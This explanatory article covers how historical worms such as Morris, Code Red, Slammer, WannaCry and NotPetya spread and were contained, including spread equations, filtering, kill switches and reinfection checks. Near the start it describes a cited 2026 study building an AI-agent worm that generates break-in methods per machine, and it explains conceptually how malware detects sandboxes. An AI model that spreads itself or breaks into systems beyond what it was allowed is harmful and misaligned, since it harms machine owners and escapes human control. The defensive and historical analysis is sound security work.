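# Fixed-logic flaws that limited computer worms, and what adaptive AI agents would change

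## What worms are and how defenders stop them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a user's help. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, his 2003 look back at the first large outbreak, Spafford distinguishes worms from viruses. A worm runs on its own and passes a fully working version of itself to other machines, while a virus attaches to another program and runs only when that program does. The name comes from the "tapeworms" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory borrowed it for programs they built in the late 1970s to do useful work across a group of cooperating machines.

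Most of the evidence on how outbreaks end comes from four later, more harmful worms. The Morris worm began spreading on 2 November 1988 and reached an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 machines, 5 to 10 per cent of the internet at the time. Its copies accumulated until some machines could do no other work. Code Red spread among Microsoft web servers in July 2001 and aimed its attack at one fixed address. CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement group in San Diego, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, spread through Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003 and stayed only in working memory. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, and any copy stopped running if it got a response from a certain web domain.

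### The cycle and its fixed logic

Every worm repeats the same cycle. A running copy picks a network address and sends it a message, called a probe. Most probes fail because no machine uses the address or the machine there lacks the weakness the worm depends on. If the probe reaches a vulnerable host, meaning a reachable machine with that weakness, the copy breaks in and installs another copy. Both copies then probe more addresses.

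Worms differ in how they find new machines and copy themselves to them. The Morris worm read files on each infected machine that listed other machines, and tried to break into those. It first sent a short starter program, which then fetched the rest of the worm from the machine it had come from. Code Red picked addresses at random. Slammer did too, but the whole worm fitted into a single message, so it found a host, broke in and copied itself in one step.

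All four worms had fixed logic, meaning that their programmers wrote these steps in advance and a running copy could not revise them when circumstances changed. An adaptive agent is an AI system that observes results and changes its plan while it runs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a worm that uses such an agent and testing it on a closed network, distinguishes "encoded logic" from "generated logic". A worm with encoded logic carries a set of break-in methods chosen beforehand and fails if none of them fits. A worm with generated logic works out an approach for each machine and can try another if the first fails. A mistake in encoded logic also recurs in every copy until somebody releases a corrected version, whereas generated logic can change while the worm runs.

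### How fast a worm spreads

For a worm that picks addresses at random, early growth depends on two numbers. Let s be the number of probes that each infected machine sends per second, and V the number of vulnerable hosts. The older internet addressing scheme, IPv4, has 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a random probe hits a vulnerable host with probability V / 2^32. Each infected machine therefore finds new victims at the rate

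K = s × V / 2^32

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues of what it would take to contain a worm, uses this formula with different letters. Halving V slows the worm exactly as much as halving s.

K describes the start of an outbreak, when nearly every vulnerable host is still uninfected. Later, more and more probes land on machines that already have the worm. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver modeled this in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, a 2002 analysis of Code Red. If *a* is the share of vulnerable hosts already infected, then *a* grows at the rate K × *a* × (1 − *a*), which produces an S-shaped curve. The number of infected machines at first doubles every 0.69/K units of time, then grows more slowly as the worm runs out of new hosts.

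For Code Red, the model gets the shape of the spread right and the speed right to within a factor of three. Moore and colleagues set their simulated version to 10 probes per second and 360,000 vulnerable hosts, which gives a K of about 3 per hour and a doubling time of 14 minutes. Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the probes that arrived at one American site on 19 July 2001 and got a K of 1.8 per hour, or a doubling every 23 minutes. That would correspond to about six probes per second. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, which implies a K of about 1.1 per hour.

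Outbreaks differ partly by chance. When Moore and colleagues ran their simulation 100 times, the worm infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable hosts within four hours, but in the worst runs it reached 80 per cent or more. A few early infections are enough to make a worm spread well ahead of the average. The formula also needs adjusting for worms that favour nearby addresses, and the version Staniford and colleagues used ignores spread inside private networks.

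The equation so far leaves out the removal of the worm from infected machines. If defenders clean a fraction c of those machines every hour, the number infected early in an outbreak grows at the rate K − c, so the outbreak shrinks if c is larger than K. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, found this threshold in their models of viruses, which then travelled mostly on floppy disks. In one simulation of 100 machines, the infection spread five times as fast as users removed it, and the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. In another, it spread 10 per cent more slowly than users removed it and died out after reaching a handful of machines. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, extends the result to networks in which machines can reach only certain others. For an outbreak to shrink there, the ratio of the cure rate to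 the infection rate has to exceed the network's spectral radius, a number that tends to be higher the more densely the machines are connected.

Defenders could realistically beat the threshold by cleaning machines when viruses spread on floppy disks and needed months or years to become common, but internet worms spread too fast for this. At 1.8 new victims per hour, defenders would have had to clean the average machine within 33 minutes of its infection. According to Moore and colleagues, it took sixteen days to fix the underlying weakness on most Code Red hosts, and thousands still had it after six weeks. When c is that far below K, defenders can hold back a spreading worm only by lowering K.

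### What each measure changes

A containment measure is anything defenders do to slow or stop a worm. The four common ones act on different parts of the model.

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patching (repairing the weakness) | Lowers V | Copies that are already running |
| Filtering (blocking the worm's messages) | Lowers the number of probes that arrive | Infected machines, and any route without a filter |
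| Isolation (cutting machines off) | Silences infected machines or puts vulnerable ones out of reach | Damage on the isolated machine |
| Cleaning (removing the worm) | Raises c | The weakness, unless someone also patches it |

Code Red's two waves show how much patching slowed the worm. It switched itself off at midnight on 19 July and became active again on 1 August with the same code, so s was unchanged. Staniford and colleagues fitted the second wave and found that K had dropped from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour, which means a little under 40 per cent as many vulnerable servers remained. Thousands of separate administrators had achieved this large reduction in less than two weeks, but the worm still spread widely again, because infections double every hour at a K of 0.7. Guan and colleagues write that patching a finite set of flaws has so far sufficed to interrupt worms. That is a fair description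 of how outbreaks end, but it gives little indication of how long they last. Patching can also be slow when a patch already exists, as with Slammer, which appeared about six months after Microsoft released the patch that would have kept it out.

Filtering works faster, because it needs no change on the vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues compared blacklists, which drop all traffic from machines known to have the worm, with content filters, which drop any message containing a pattern, or signature, typical of the worm. They assumed that every uninfected machine on the internet took part and asked how quickly defenders had to react to keep a Code Red-like worm below 1 per cent of vulnerable hosts for a day. Defenders had 20 minutes after each infection to put the blacklist in force, but two hours for the content filter. The content filter allows more time because one signature covers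 all copies of the worm as long as they look alike, while a blacklist needs a new entry for every infected machine. If every copy needed its own signature, the content filter would do no better than the blacklist.

The share of internet traffic that filters cover matters as much as how fast they react. In a simulation, Code Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts in a day when filters were placed at the customer networks of three quarters of the networks that make up the internet. Filters at the 40 best-connected networks kept infections below 5 per cent, because most traffic crosses one of those networks. Against a worm ten times as fast, filters at even the 100 best-connected networks could not hold infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. The worm spread over the roughly 1 per cent of routes between hosts that those filters did not cover.

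In practice, filters have often come too late to affect a worm's spread. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved congested networks, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003), from the American response centre CERT/CC, therefore recommended filters only in addition to the patch. Defenders can also limit how many new machines each computer may contact per second, which lowers s at the source. If everyone adopted this limit, worms might spread up to ten times more slowly, though growth would still be exponential.

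Isolation is the bluntest of the four. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes measures from unplugging one computer to cutting a whole section of a network off from the internet. An organisation can also shut down the service through which the worm enters, which takes its machines out of V for as long as the service is off. The disruption depends on the service. Blocking the port that Slammer used caused few sites problems, but a company that sells through its website cannot block web traffic for long. Isolation can also delay repairs. In 1988 some sites disconnected themselves to keep the Morris worm out, and Spafford notes that this slowed the delivery of instructions for stopping it. Souppaya and Scarfone prefer to move infected machines to a separate network where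 they can still receive patches. They also warn that malware on a disconnected machine may go on destroying files there.

Cleaning an infected machine without patching it leaves it vulnerable to the same worm. CAIDA noted that restarting a machine removed the first version of Code Red but left the machine open to the next probe. Reinfection can mean that a worm reaches a machine that was cleaned but not patched, or one that still has the worm. If defenders only clean machines, and do so more slowly than the worm's spread rate, K, the outbreak settles at a level where new infections balance removals. In the model, that level is four machines in five when the worm spreads five times as fast as people remove it. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore count fixing the weakness as part of removing the malware.

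### Four things a flaw can do

Flaws in a worm's own instructions can also help defenders. A flaw can stop the spread, weaken the attack, expose the worm, or make one machine easier to clean. In the model, only stopping the spread changes K, reducing it to zero or close to it.

WannaCry's reaction to a web domain was a flaw of this kind. A copy that quits sends no probes, so its s is zero, even on an unpatched machine whose owner may never have heard of the worm. No administrator has to do anything on the machine. Other flaws weaken only the attack, meaning whatever a worm does besides spreading. Code Red was supposed to flood a website with traffic, but it targeted only one address, so the site's defenders could move it to another. The infected servers stayed infected and went on probing.

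A flaw that exposes a worm affects when people start to respond, but doesn't directly change K or c. In Spafford's account, the Morris worm's most noticeable effect was the pile-up of its copies, and people soon notice a worm that brings machines to a halt. The value of an early warning depends on how fast the worm spreads. If it takes most of a day, a few extra hours to respond can decide the outcome. Such a warning would not have changed the number of hosts Slammer infected, because Slammer reached most of them within ten minutes.

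Slammer was easier to clean up because it existed only in memory, so a restart erased it. AusCERT, the Australian response team, passed on the advice to reboot and then patch, since only the patch prevented reinfection. The ease of removal makes c somewhat higher for each machine that someone attends to, but people still have to attend to the machines one at a time.

A flaw can also slow a worm without stopping it. The first version of Code Red did not infect many machines because its faulty random number generator made every copy target the same addresses. A version with that fault corrected appeared six days later and did the damage.

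## Exit checks and the domain that stopped WannaCry

An exit check is a test in a worm's code that makes a copy of the worm stop running if a certain condition holds. WannaCry's exit check tried to contact a particular web domain and stopped the copy if the domain responded. A security researcher registered that domain on the afternoon of 12 May 2017, a few hours into the outbreak, and from then on any new copy that could reach it quit as soon as it started. An exit check is a kill switch if outsiders can trigger it, whether or not the worm's author intended that.

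### The afternoon of 12 May 2017

WannaCry entered Windows computers through a weakness in the software they use to share files over a network. Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it. The worm encrypted files and demanded about $300 in Bitcoin to restore them. It also probed other machines on the same network and at random internet addresses.

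Requests for the domain show roughly when the worm began to spread. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, date the first ones to 8:24 am British time. The health service in England declared a major incident at 4 pm, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher known online as MalwareTech, was taking the week off. As he recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm and found a platform for sharing security warnings full of reports from hospitals. Another researcher helped him get a copy of the worm. He ran it on a test machine, saw it contact an unregistered domain, and promptly registered it. *massive outbreak of ransomware variant infects large amounts of computers* (2017), posted the same day by the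 Dutch security company Fox-IT, gives the registration time as 4:08 pm British time.

Registering the domain was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand like it in the previous year. Criminals often control infected machines through web domains, so a researcher who registers an unclaimed one can see which machines try to contact it. He pointed this one at a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the traffic malware sends to a domain. He planned to track the infections and help warn the victims, and did not know that a reply from his server would make the worm quit.

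Hutchins needed more than two hours to find out what registering the domain had done. Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at Talos asked him for his copy of the worm and then could not get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to investigate, because the sinkhole servers were close to their maximum load. At about 6:23 pm he asked an employee to check whether the worm's domain would change over time, as some malware's domains do. Five minutes later the employee reported that registering the domain had apparently set off the encryption. Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had just posted the opposite conclusion, that the worm no longer ran now that the domain responded.

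Hutchins settled the question by running the same file twice. Nothing happened when the domain was reachable. He then changed a setting on the test machine so the connection would fail, and the worm encrypted the machine.

The National Audit Office dates the kill switch to that evening, which fits when Hutchins understood what he had done, but the switch had been working since the domain went live in the afternoon. According to Lee and colleagues, requests for the domain kept rising until shortly after 6 pm, about two hours after its registration. Copies that had started earlier were presumably still breaking into new machines, where each new copy requested the domain and quit.

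### How the check works

Before a copy of WannaCry does any damage, it runs the check by sending an ordinary web request to a domain name written into its code. If it gets a reply, it exits. If the request fails, it installs itself to restart with Windows, encrypts files and begins probing other machines. Didier Stevens (2017), in *Quickpost*, reports that any reply from a web server is enough to stop it, even an error page.

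Whether the request succeeds depends on the local network as well as on the domain, as four cases show.

| Situation | What happens to the request | What the copy does | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the registration | It fails, because the domain does not exist | Encrypts and spreads | Register the domain |
| After the registration, with a direct connection | The sinkhole replies | Quits | Keep the sinkhole online |
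| Behind a web proxy, with no direct connection | It fails, because it never leaves the network | Encrypts and spreads | Answer the request from a web server inside the network |
| On a network whose filter blocks the domain | It fails, because the filter stops it | Encrypts and spreads | Lift the block, or answer from inside the network |

An organisation's computers can often reach the internet only through a web proxy, a server that fetches web pages for them. WannaCry didn't use the proxy. When Stevens tested the worm on a network with a proxy and no direct connection, it infected the machine. When he altered his copy to use the proxy, it reached the domain and quit, so nothing else had been blocking the connection.

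This exception could leave a whole organisation exposed. A copy that quit sent no probes, so registering the domain in effect reduced V, the number of vulnerable hosts, to those that could not reach the domain. That was a large reduction across the internet. But WannaCry also probed the local network, and in a company that sent all its web traffic through a proxy, the neighbouring machines could not reach the domain either, so the registration had no effect there.

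Filters were a problem because defenders normally block domains that malware contacts, which usually carry the attackers' instructions. DomainTools' *WannaCry* (2017) describes this domain as an exception, and Microsoft told administrators not to block it. *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017) from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, called it "imperative to enable access to this domain". For networks where a proxy prevented access, CERT-EU suggested redirecting the request to a local web server. It also recommended monitoring these requests, since the machines making them were most likely infected.

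Some networks may have blocked the domain anyway. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the sinkhole and employed Hutchins, mentions internet providers and firewall operators as possible culprits. Johannes Ullrich also advised against blocking in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary* (2017). One of his readers reported that his provider in the Netherlands had cut off his connection after he opened a page that linked to the domain and his browser looked up the name in advance. The provider confirmed that the lookup was the reason. The reader pointed out that a computer on which WannaCry was just starting would have been cut off too, and the worm would have gone ahead. Hutchins credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with helping to ensure that nobody mistook his sinkhole for a criminal server.

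Isolation had the same drawback. A machine without a connection gets no reply from the domain, and one of Stevens' readers confirmed that WannaCry encrypted an offline test machine. Disconnecting a network from the internet left any copy already inside free to spread among the unpatched machines there.

### A safety stop or a failed test

WannaCry's creators have never explained the check. Fox-IT described it on the day of the outbreak as a kill switch built into the code, and some analysts have taken it for a deliberate safety stop that would let the creators end the outbreak by registering the domain if the worm got out of hand. But anyone else could register it first, and Fox-IT called it a sloppy mistake to leave the domain unregistered in such a large campaign.

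Hutchins came to believe that the check was a clumsy test for analysis environments. Researchers study malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no harm. Some sandboxes imitate the internet by answering every request a program makes, even for domains that do not exist. Malware can detect such a sandbox by requesting an unregistered domain. If a reply comes back, the malware is almost certainly in a sandbox, and it quits to hide its behavior from the researcher. This would explain why WannaCry stopped when it received a reply, whereas most malware needs a reply to get its instructions.

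Such a test works only while the domain does not exist, so the name has to vary. Hutchins compares WannaCry with Necurs, an earlier piece of malware that requests five random domains and quits if all five lead to the same address. Nobody can register those names in advance because they are random, and if one of them happened to exist, its address would differ from the others. WannaCry requested a single name that was the same in every copy, and anyone who ran the worm could see it. Once Hutchins owned that name, every copy that could reach the domain got the same result it would have got in a sandbox, and quit. No copy could check the result by trying a second name, because the programmers had not written that step.

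Analysts lean towards the sandbox explanation. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, Peter Mackenzie considers it more likely than a deliberate stop, but adds that only the worm's authors could confirm it. Kryptos Logic also presumes a sandbox test gone wrong. DomainTools suggests that the behaviour may simply have been a bug. In *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, Martijn Grooten (2017) finds neither main explanation satisfying. It is well known in the field that researchers quickly register the unclaimed domains they find in malware, so a fixed name was a poor choice for either purpose.

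The domain itself gives little indication of whether the check was a sandbox test or a safety stop. It was unregistered, as a sandbox test requires, but so would be the domain for a safety stop that WannaCry's developers had not yet used. Lee and colleagues thought the name looked almost as if somebody had typed it by hand, since most of its characters come from the top and middle rows of a keyboard. A hand-typed name would suit either purpose, because both need a name that nobody already owns. The sandbox explanation does have a precedent in Necurs.

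Registering such domains was so common that, in Grooten's view, someone was bound to register this one, and Hutchins was simply the first. If so, the defenders' luck was that the registration stopped the worm and that Hutchins registered the domain within hours.

### What the switch left undone

Registering the domain did not help machines that the worm had already encrypted, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said at the time in a statement reported in eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*. In England, the worm had locked 34 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, out of devices. The National Audit Office counts another 21 trusts that contacted the domain but were not locked out. The worm may have reached them after the registration, but their own security staff may instead have contacted the domain while investigating, so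 a request to it did not prove an infection.

Copies already running kept spreading because a copy requests the domain only when it starts. According to Kryptos Logic, each copy probes for 24 hours, then stops until the machine is restarted, and it repeats the check at every restart. Most of the early copies would therefore have stopped probing within a day of the registration, but those on machines that could not reach the domain would resume at the next restart.

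The kill switch also left unpatched machines open to the worm, since a new copy had to arrive and start before it could make its request. Kryptos Logic describes one organisation that showed no sign of WannaCry in the first 72 hours. A single infection appeared there on 18 May, and by 25 May the sinkhole had received close to 150,000 requests from that organisation. Kryptos Logic estimated that at least 15,000 machines had sent those requests.

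The people responsible for those machines had little reason to notice the infection, because their files were intact. Kryptos Logic suspected that many organisations did not know they were exposed. WannaCry's flaw hurt defenders in this way, because patching seems less urgent when an infection is hard to notice. Other malware was already using the same unpatched weakness to mine cryptocurrency or install backdoors, and CERT-EU warned that most of those programs had no kill switch. Hutchins urged people to patch as soon as he had explained the check, because anyone could release a version of WannaCry without it, and such versions soon appeared.

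### Keeping the domain online

Because every copy repeats its request at each restart, the sinkhole had to stay online for as long as infected or unpatched machines remained. Attackers soon tried to knock it offline by flooding it with traffic. The first flood came from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices already known for taking down major websites, and many more followed. Kryptos Logic's staff worked through the first night, and companies including Cloudflare and Amazon provided backup. Two days after halting the outbreak, Hutchins reported that somebody had also tried to steal the domain, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch*.

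If one of the floods had succeeded, the outbreak would not have come back all at once. BGR's *Hackers Are Trying To Bring The WannaCry Ransomware Back From The Dead*, which draws on reporting by Wired, attributes this to the 24-hour limit on probing, which many copies had already reached. But any infected machine that restarted while the domain was unreachable would have begun probing again, and each machine it broke into would have become another source of infection. Kryptos Logic thought the first 48 hours were the most dangerous.

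In March 2018, after the outbreak had left the news, the sinkhole still received about 100 million connection attempts from 2.7 million internet addresses, according to Kryptos Logic's *Introducing Telltale and Addressing the Lingering Wannacry Threat* (2018). Jamie Hankins, whom Mackenzie credits along with Hutchins for registering the domain, said it had prevented about 60 million ransomware attacks in June 2019 alone.

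A local failure could restart the worm even while the sinkhole was working. Kryptos Logic gives the example of a small business that relied on the public domain. If its router restarted or lost its connection, an infected machine nearby could spread the worm to any unpatched computer, and this time the files would be encrypted. A large company that answered the request from its own server depended on that server instead, and a routine update or a changed rule could disable it. Networks deliberately isolated from the internet, as many industrial systems are, had neither protection if the worm got in. Kryptos Logic was promoting its own monitoring service in the same post, but these risks follow from how the check works. In 2018 it linked the warning to recent outbreaks at Boeing, Honda and state agencies in Connecticut.

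### Exit checks that protected one machine

Code Red and NotPetya also had exit checks, but theirs looked for a file on the machine itself. Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye found Code Red's check in July 2001. Alan Hannan (2001) forwarded their analysis to a mailing list for network operators in *Re: Code Red*. They reported that the worm looked for a file called "notworm" on the server's main drive. If the file was there, the worm went dormant and did not try to infect other servers. They called this a "lysine deficiency", after the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*, whose makers engineered them to die without lysine supplements.

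Code Red repeated its check before each new attempt to spread, whereas WannaCry checked only when it started. In principle, an administrator could therefore have stopped Code Red from spreading from an infected server by creating the file, without restarting the server. But somebody had to do this on every server, and it didn't fix the weakness. Installing the patch and restarting took a little more effort but removed both the worm and the weakness, so the file was of little practical use.

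NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, mainly in Ukraine, and made infected computers unusable by encrypting their disks. Amit Serper, a researcher at Cybereason, found that it stopped if the Windows folder already contained a file with its own filename. Users could protect a computer by creating an empty file called "perfc" in that folder. Such a file was more useful against NotPetya than against Code Red because the patch alone was not enough. NotPetya could also use passwords collected from one machine to enter others on the same network, including patched ones.

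Some companies announced that they had found a kill switch for NotPetya. In MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017), Hutchins dismissed this as "nothing more than PR", since people could trigger the check only by changing files on their own computers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston security researcher discovers 'vaccine' for Petya ransomware* reports that Serper agreed it was not a general kill switch like WannaCry's and called it a temporary workaround. Registering WannaCry's domain had protected every machine that could reach it, while the NotPetya file protected one computer at a time, and only if its owner acted before the attack.

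The protection came too late for most victims. NotPetya spread only within local networks and shut each machine down an hour after infecting it, so MalwareTech judged that the damage was already done. Trend Micro's *Frequently Asked Questions* also explains that NotPetya looked for a file matching whatever name it was currently using, so the protective file would not have stopped a copy with another name. NotPetya normally created this file itself, which suggests that its developers meant the check to keep it from running twice on the same machine.

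## Reinfection control and the overload caused by the Morris worm

A fast-spreading worm keeps reaching machines it has already infected. If every new copy keeps running, the copies pile up until the machine can do little else, and people notice. If each new copy instead checks for an earlier one and quits if it finds one, defenders can keep the worm out with a decoy, a harmless program that answers the check as a real copy would. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, tried to avoid both problems in the worm he released on 2 November 1988. Its copies checked for one another, but about one in seven skipped the check and kept running.

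*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld Morris's conviction, explains his reasoning. He wanted the worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it. He knew that several copies on one machine could slow it down and reveal the worm. He also worried that other programmers would fake the presence of an earlier copy. He chose the one-in-seven rate as a compromise, but he underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine.

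### How two copies chose one to quit

In the court's simplified account, the worm asked each computer whether it already had a copy, and every seventh time the answer was yes it copied itself anyway. The code worked differently. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, reconstructed the steps from three reverse-engineered versions. His account matches two others on almost every point, those of Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, and of Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. A new copy installed itself and began running before it checked for anything, so the check took place between two copies on the same machine:

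1. The new copy tried to break into other machines.
2. It drew a random number. With a probability of one in seven, it skipped the rest of the check and never took part in one again. Spafford calls such copies "immortal".
3. Otherwise it looked for a copy that was already on the machine and listening for newcomers. If it found none, it became the listener.
4. If it found one, the two exchanged set numbers to confirm that both were real copies.
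5. Each sent the other a random number. If the sum was even, the newcomer marked itself to quit, and if it was odd, the listener did. A newcomer that won became the new listener.
6. The marked copy went on working and quit only after it had done a certain amount of password guessing.

Seeley's account reverses odd and even, which doesn't change the probabilities. Each copy had its own one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and the code didn't count yes answers. When two copies met, the older one was as likely to quit as the newer. Spafford guessed from the code alone that the one-in-seven rule was a precaution against decoys, and the court's account supports his guess.

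### Seventy more arrivals

Even if the check had worked perfectly, copies would have accumulated. Suppose one copy is listening on a machine and 70 more arrive. On average, 10 of them skip the check and stay. Each of the other 60 contacts whichever copy is listening at the time, and one of the two quits, so those 60 leave the total unchanged. The machine ends up with 11 copies. The number of extra copies would vary by chance, usually between 5 and 15. Another 70 arrivals would add about 10 more, and the extra copies would stay until somebody killed them or restarted the machine.

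Morris expected restarts to limit the number of copies on each computer. According to the court, people typically shut a computer down once every week or two, which erased any copies on it. If only seven copies had arrived between restarts, the one-in-seven rule would have left about one extra, and probably nobody would have noticed. Copies actually tried to arrive far more often. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) mentions a machine at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell computers in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 permanent copies would have built up in that time, even if the check for existing copies had worked perfectly.

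### Why quitting came late or failed

A copy that lost the toss kept running until it had tried more than ten words from its built-in list of likely passwords. It tried only two words between rounds of attacks on other machines. Seeley calculated that reaching that point took more than 15 minutes, during which the copy attacked at least eight other hosts.

The delay more than doubles the number of copies in the example. If the 70 copies arrive at one a minute, about 13 losers from the previous 15 minutes are still running when the seventieth arrives, so the machine has 24 copies instead of 11. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload. That is plausible for a machine that the worm attacked all night, but less so for the early stages, because with steady arrivals the losers waiting to quit outnumber the permanent copies for the first hour and a half,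 even at Seeley's minimum delay.

One of the first proposed defences was to alter the system software so that every copy of the worm would start out marked to quit. Eichin and Rochlis report that this did almost nothing, because a marked copy still had a lot of work to do before it quit. A decoy would probably have had the same weakness. It could have limited the number of copies on one machine, but each copy it caused to quit would first have attacked several other machines.

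Any error during the check also made a copy permanent. Eichin and Rochlis describe three ways this could happen. If several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of one another, none found a listener, so all tried to become one, and those that failed stopped trying and stayed. If several copies contacted the same listener together and it lost to the first, it broke off contact with the others, and they stayed as well. On a slow or busy machine, a copy could also time out while waiting for an answer.

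Running out of time was the most damaging of these errors because each copy that stayed added to the load, which made the next check more likely to fail. Installing a new copy also took processor time, since the worm had to build itself on each machine. Another bug made listening copies slow to answer. Spafford found that a counter in the code never advanced, so a copy ran through its simplest password guesses for every account on the machine without pausing to listen for new copies.

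Meanwhile, the worm kept returning to machines it had already infected. Each copy kept a list of the machines it had infected but did not pass the list to the copies it made, so those copies attacked the machine they had come from and one another's machines. After 12 hours, a copy also cleared its own list and could attack the same machines again.

Spafford gives one further cause that does not hold up. He writes that copies could have multiplied exponentially on a local network because a copy tried its own network after failing to infect a machine elsewhere, but he also notes that a separate bug kept this route from ever reaching local machines. Eichin and Rochlis reached the same conclusion, and they never saw the worm attack a randomly generated address when they watched it run. Copies more likely found their neighbours in system files that listed trusted machines. Seeley thought those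 files would include nearly all the neighbours.

### The load as an alarm

Seeley's record of the main computer science machine at the University of Utah shows how quickly the copies built up. The load average in the table is roughly the number of programs waiting to run, averaged over a minute. It was between 0.5 and 2 on a normal evening, and a load above 20 slowed the machine drastically.

| Time since infection | State of the machine |
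|---|---|
| 32 minutes | Load of 5, enough to slow responses noticeably |
| 52 minutes | Load of 7 |
| 72 minutes | Load of 16 |
| 77 minutes | Limit of 100 active programs reached, machine unusable |
| 91 minutes | Jeff Forys, an administrator, kills the copies |
| 112 minutes | Load of 27 after reinfection |
| 120 minutes | Forys shuts the machine down |
| 152 minutes | Load of 37, although Forys keeps killing copies |

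Restarting was the remedy Morris had counted on to keep the numbers down, and it failed here because new copies arrived within minutes.

The same overload led to the worm's discovery at Berkeley. The worm reached a gateway machine there at 10:04 pm Eastern time, four or five hours after its release, and Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley soon found it because they noticed an unusual load. By 11:40 pm the Berkeley staff had worked out two of the ways it entered machines and were shutting down other network services as a precaution.

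Elsewhere people noticed the load but misread it. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais took the worm for a runaway local program. His group killed the suspicious programs, went out for dinner, and only then realized that the attack was coming from the network. Spafford found Purdue's machines heavily loaded at 7:30 on Thursday morning, blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. A warning and a partial fix were already in his mail, but the machines were too overloaded for him to read it.

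### Analysis, fixes and disconnections

Teams at Berkeley and MIT led the analysis. They captured copies of the worm and translated the machine code into readable source code, dividing the routines among themselves and exchanging results. Both teams had finished most of this work by Friday morning, a day and a half after the release. The MIT team also ran the worm on a machine separated from the rest of the network by a bridge, and used a second machine behind the bridge to record the traffic and see what the worm attacked. They could soon tell the public that the worm did not destroy data or try to.

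Just before 6 am on Thursday, before the analysis of the worm was complete, Keith Bostic of Berkeley published a patch for the mail program it exploited. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The worm needed the compiler to build itself, so renaming it worked however the worm got in. The patch alone was not enough because the worm had other ways in, and by Thursday afternoon staff at Purdue had found it again on machines with the new mail program.

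One of those other ways was a flaw in "finger", a service that gave out information about a machine's users. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the attack around 8 am on Thursday, but his colleagues did not read his message about it for 12 hours. Bostic published a fix at 10:18 that evening. About an hour earlier, Purdue's staff had confirmed that the worm could not install itself if the temporary folder it used already contained a directory with a certain name. Like the files that protected computers from Code Red and NotPetya, the directory protected only the machine it was on.

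Many sites cut their links to the outside. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges between the military network and the research network for almost a day, and one centre at the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines. Disconnecting completely was inconvenient but kept the worm out. Some sites turned off only their mail, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake because the worm could still get in by other routes and the sites no longer received emailed advice about it. Other sites that relied on them to relay mail lost it too.

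The most useful warning was among the delayed messages. When Morris saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 am on Thursday, Sudduth posted an anonymous message with three steps for stopping the worm. It covered the finger flaw more than four hours before Wang worked it out and nearly 19 hours before Bostic's fix. A major mail gateway that should have passed the message on was shut down to fight the worm. The routing record printed by Eichin and Rochlis shows that the message reached the mailing list's computer early on Saturday, almost two days after it was sent. Seeley also gives almost two days, although Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at the gateway at 20 hours. An ordinary warning could take half a day. One that Spafford sent at 8:18 am on Thursday reached the University of Maryland at 9 pm.

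MIT and Berkeley stayed connected, so they could exchange code and publish fixes. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credits the patches with stopping the worm and says it was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

The usual estimate of about 6,000 infected machines began as a guess. On Thursday evening a television crew interviewed two MIT officials, who said that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 per cent "a pure guess". Applying it to all 60,000 hosts gives 6,000. Some reporters explained the calculation, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

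The number then appeared in official documents. Hoy, Brewer and colleagues (1989) write in *Computer Security*, a US General Accounting Office report, that the worm "reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers". Spafford estimates that less than 5 per cent of machines were infected, which would be under 3,000, and Seeley says only "hundreds or thousands".

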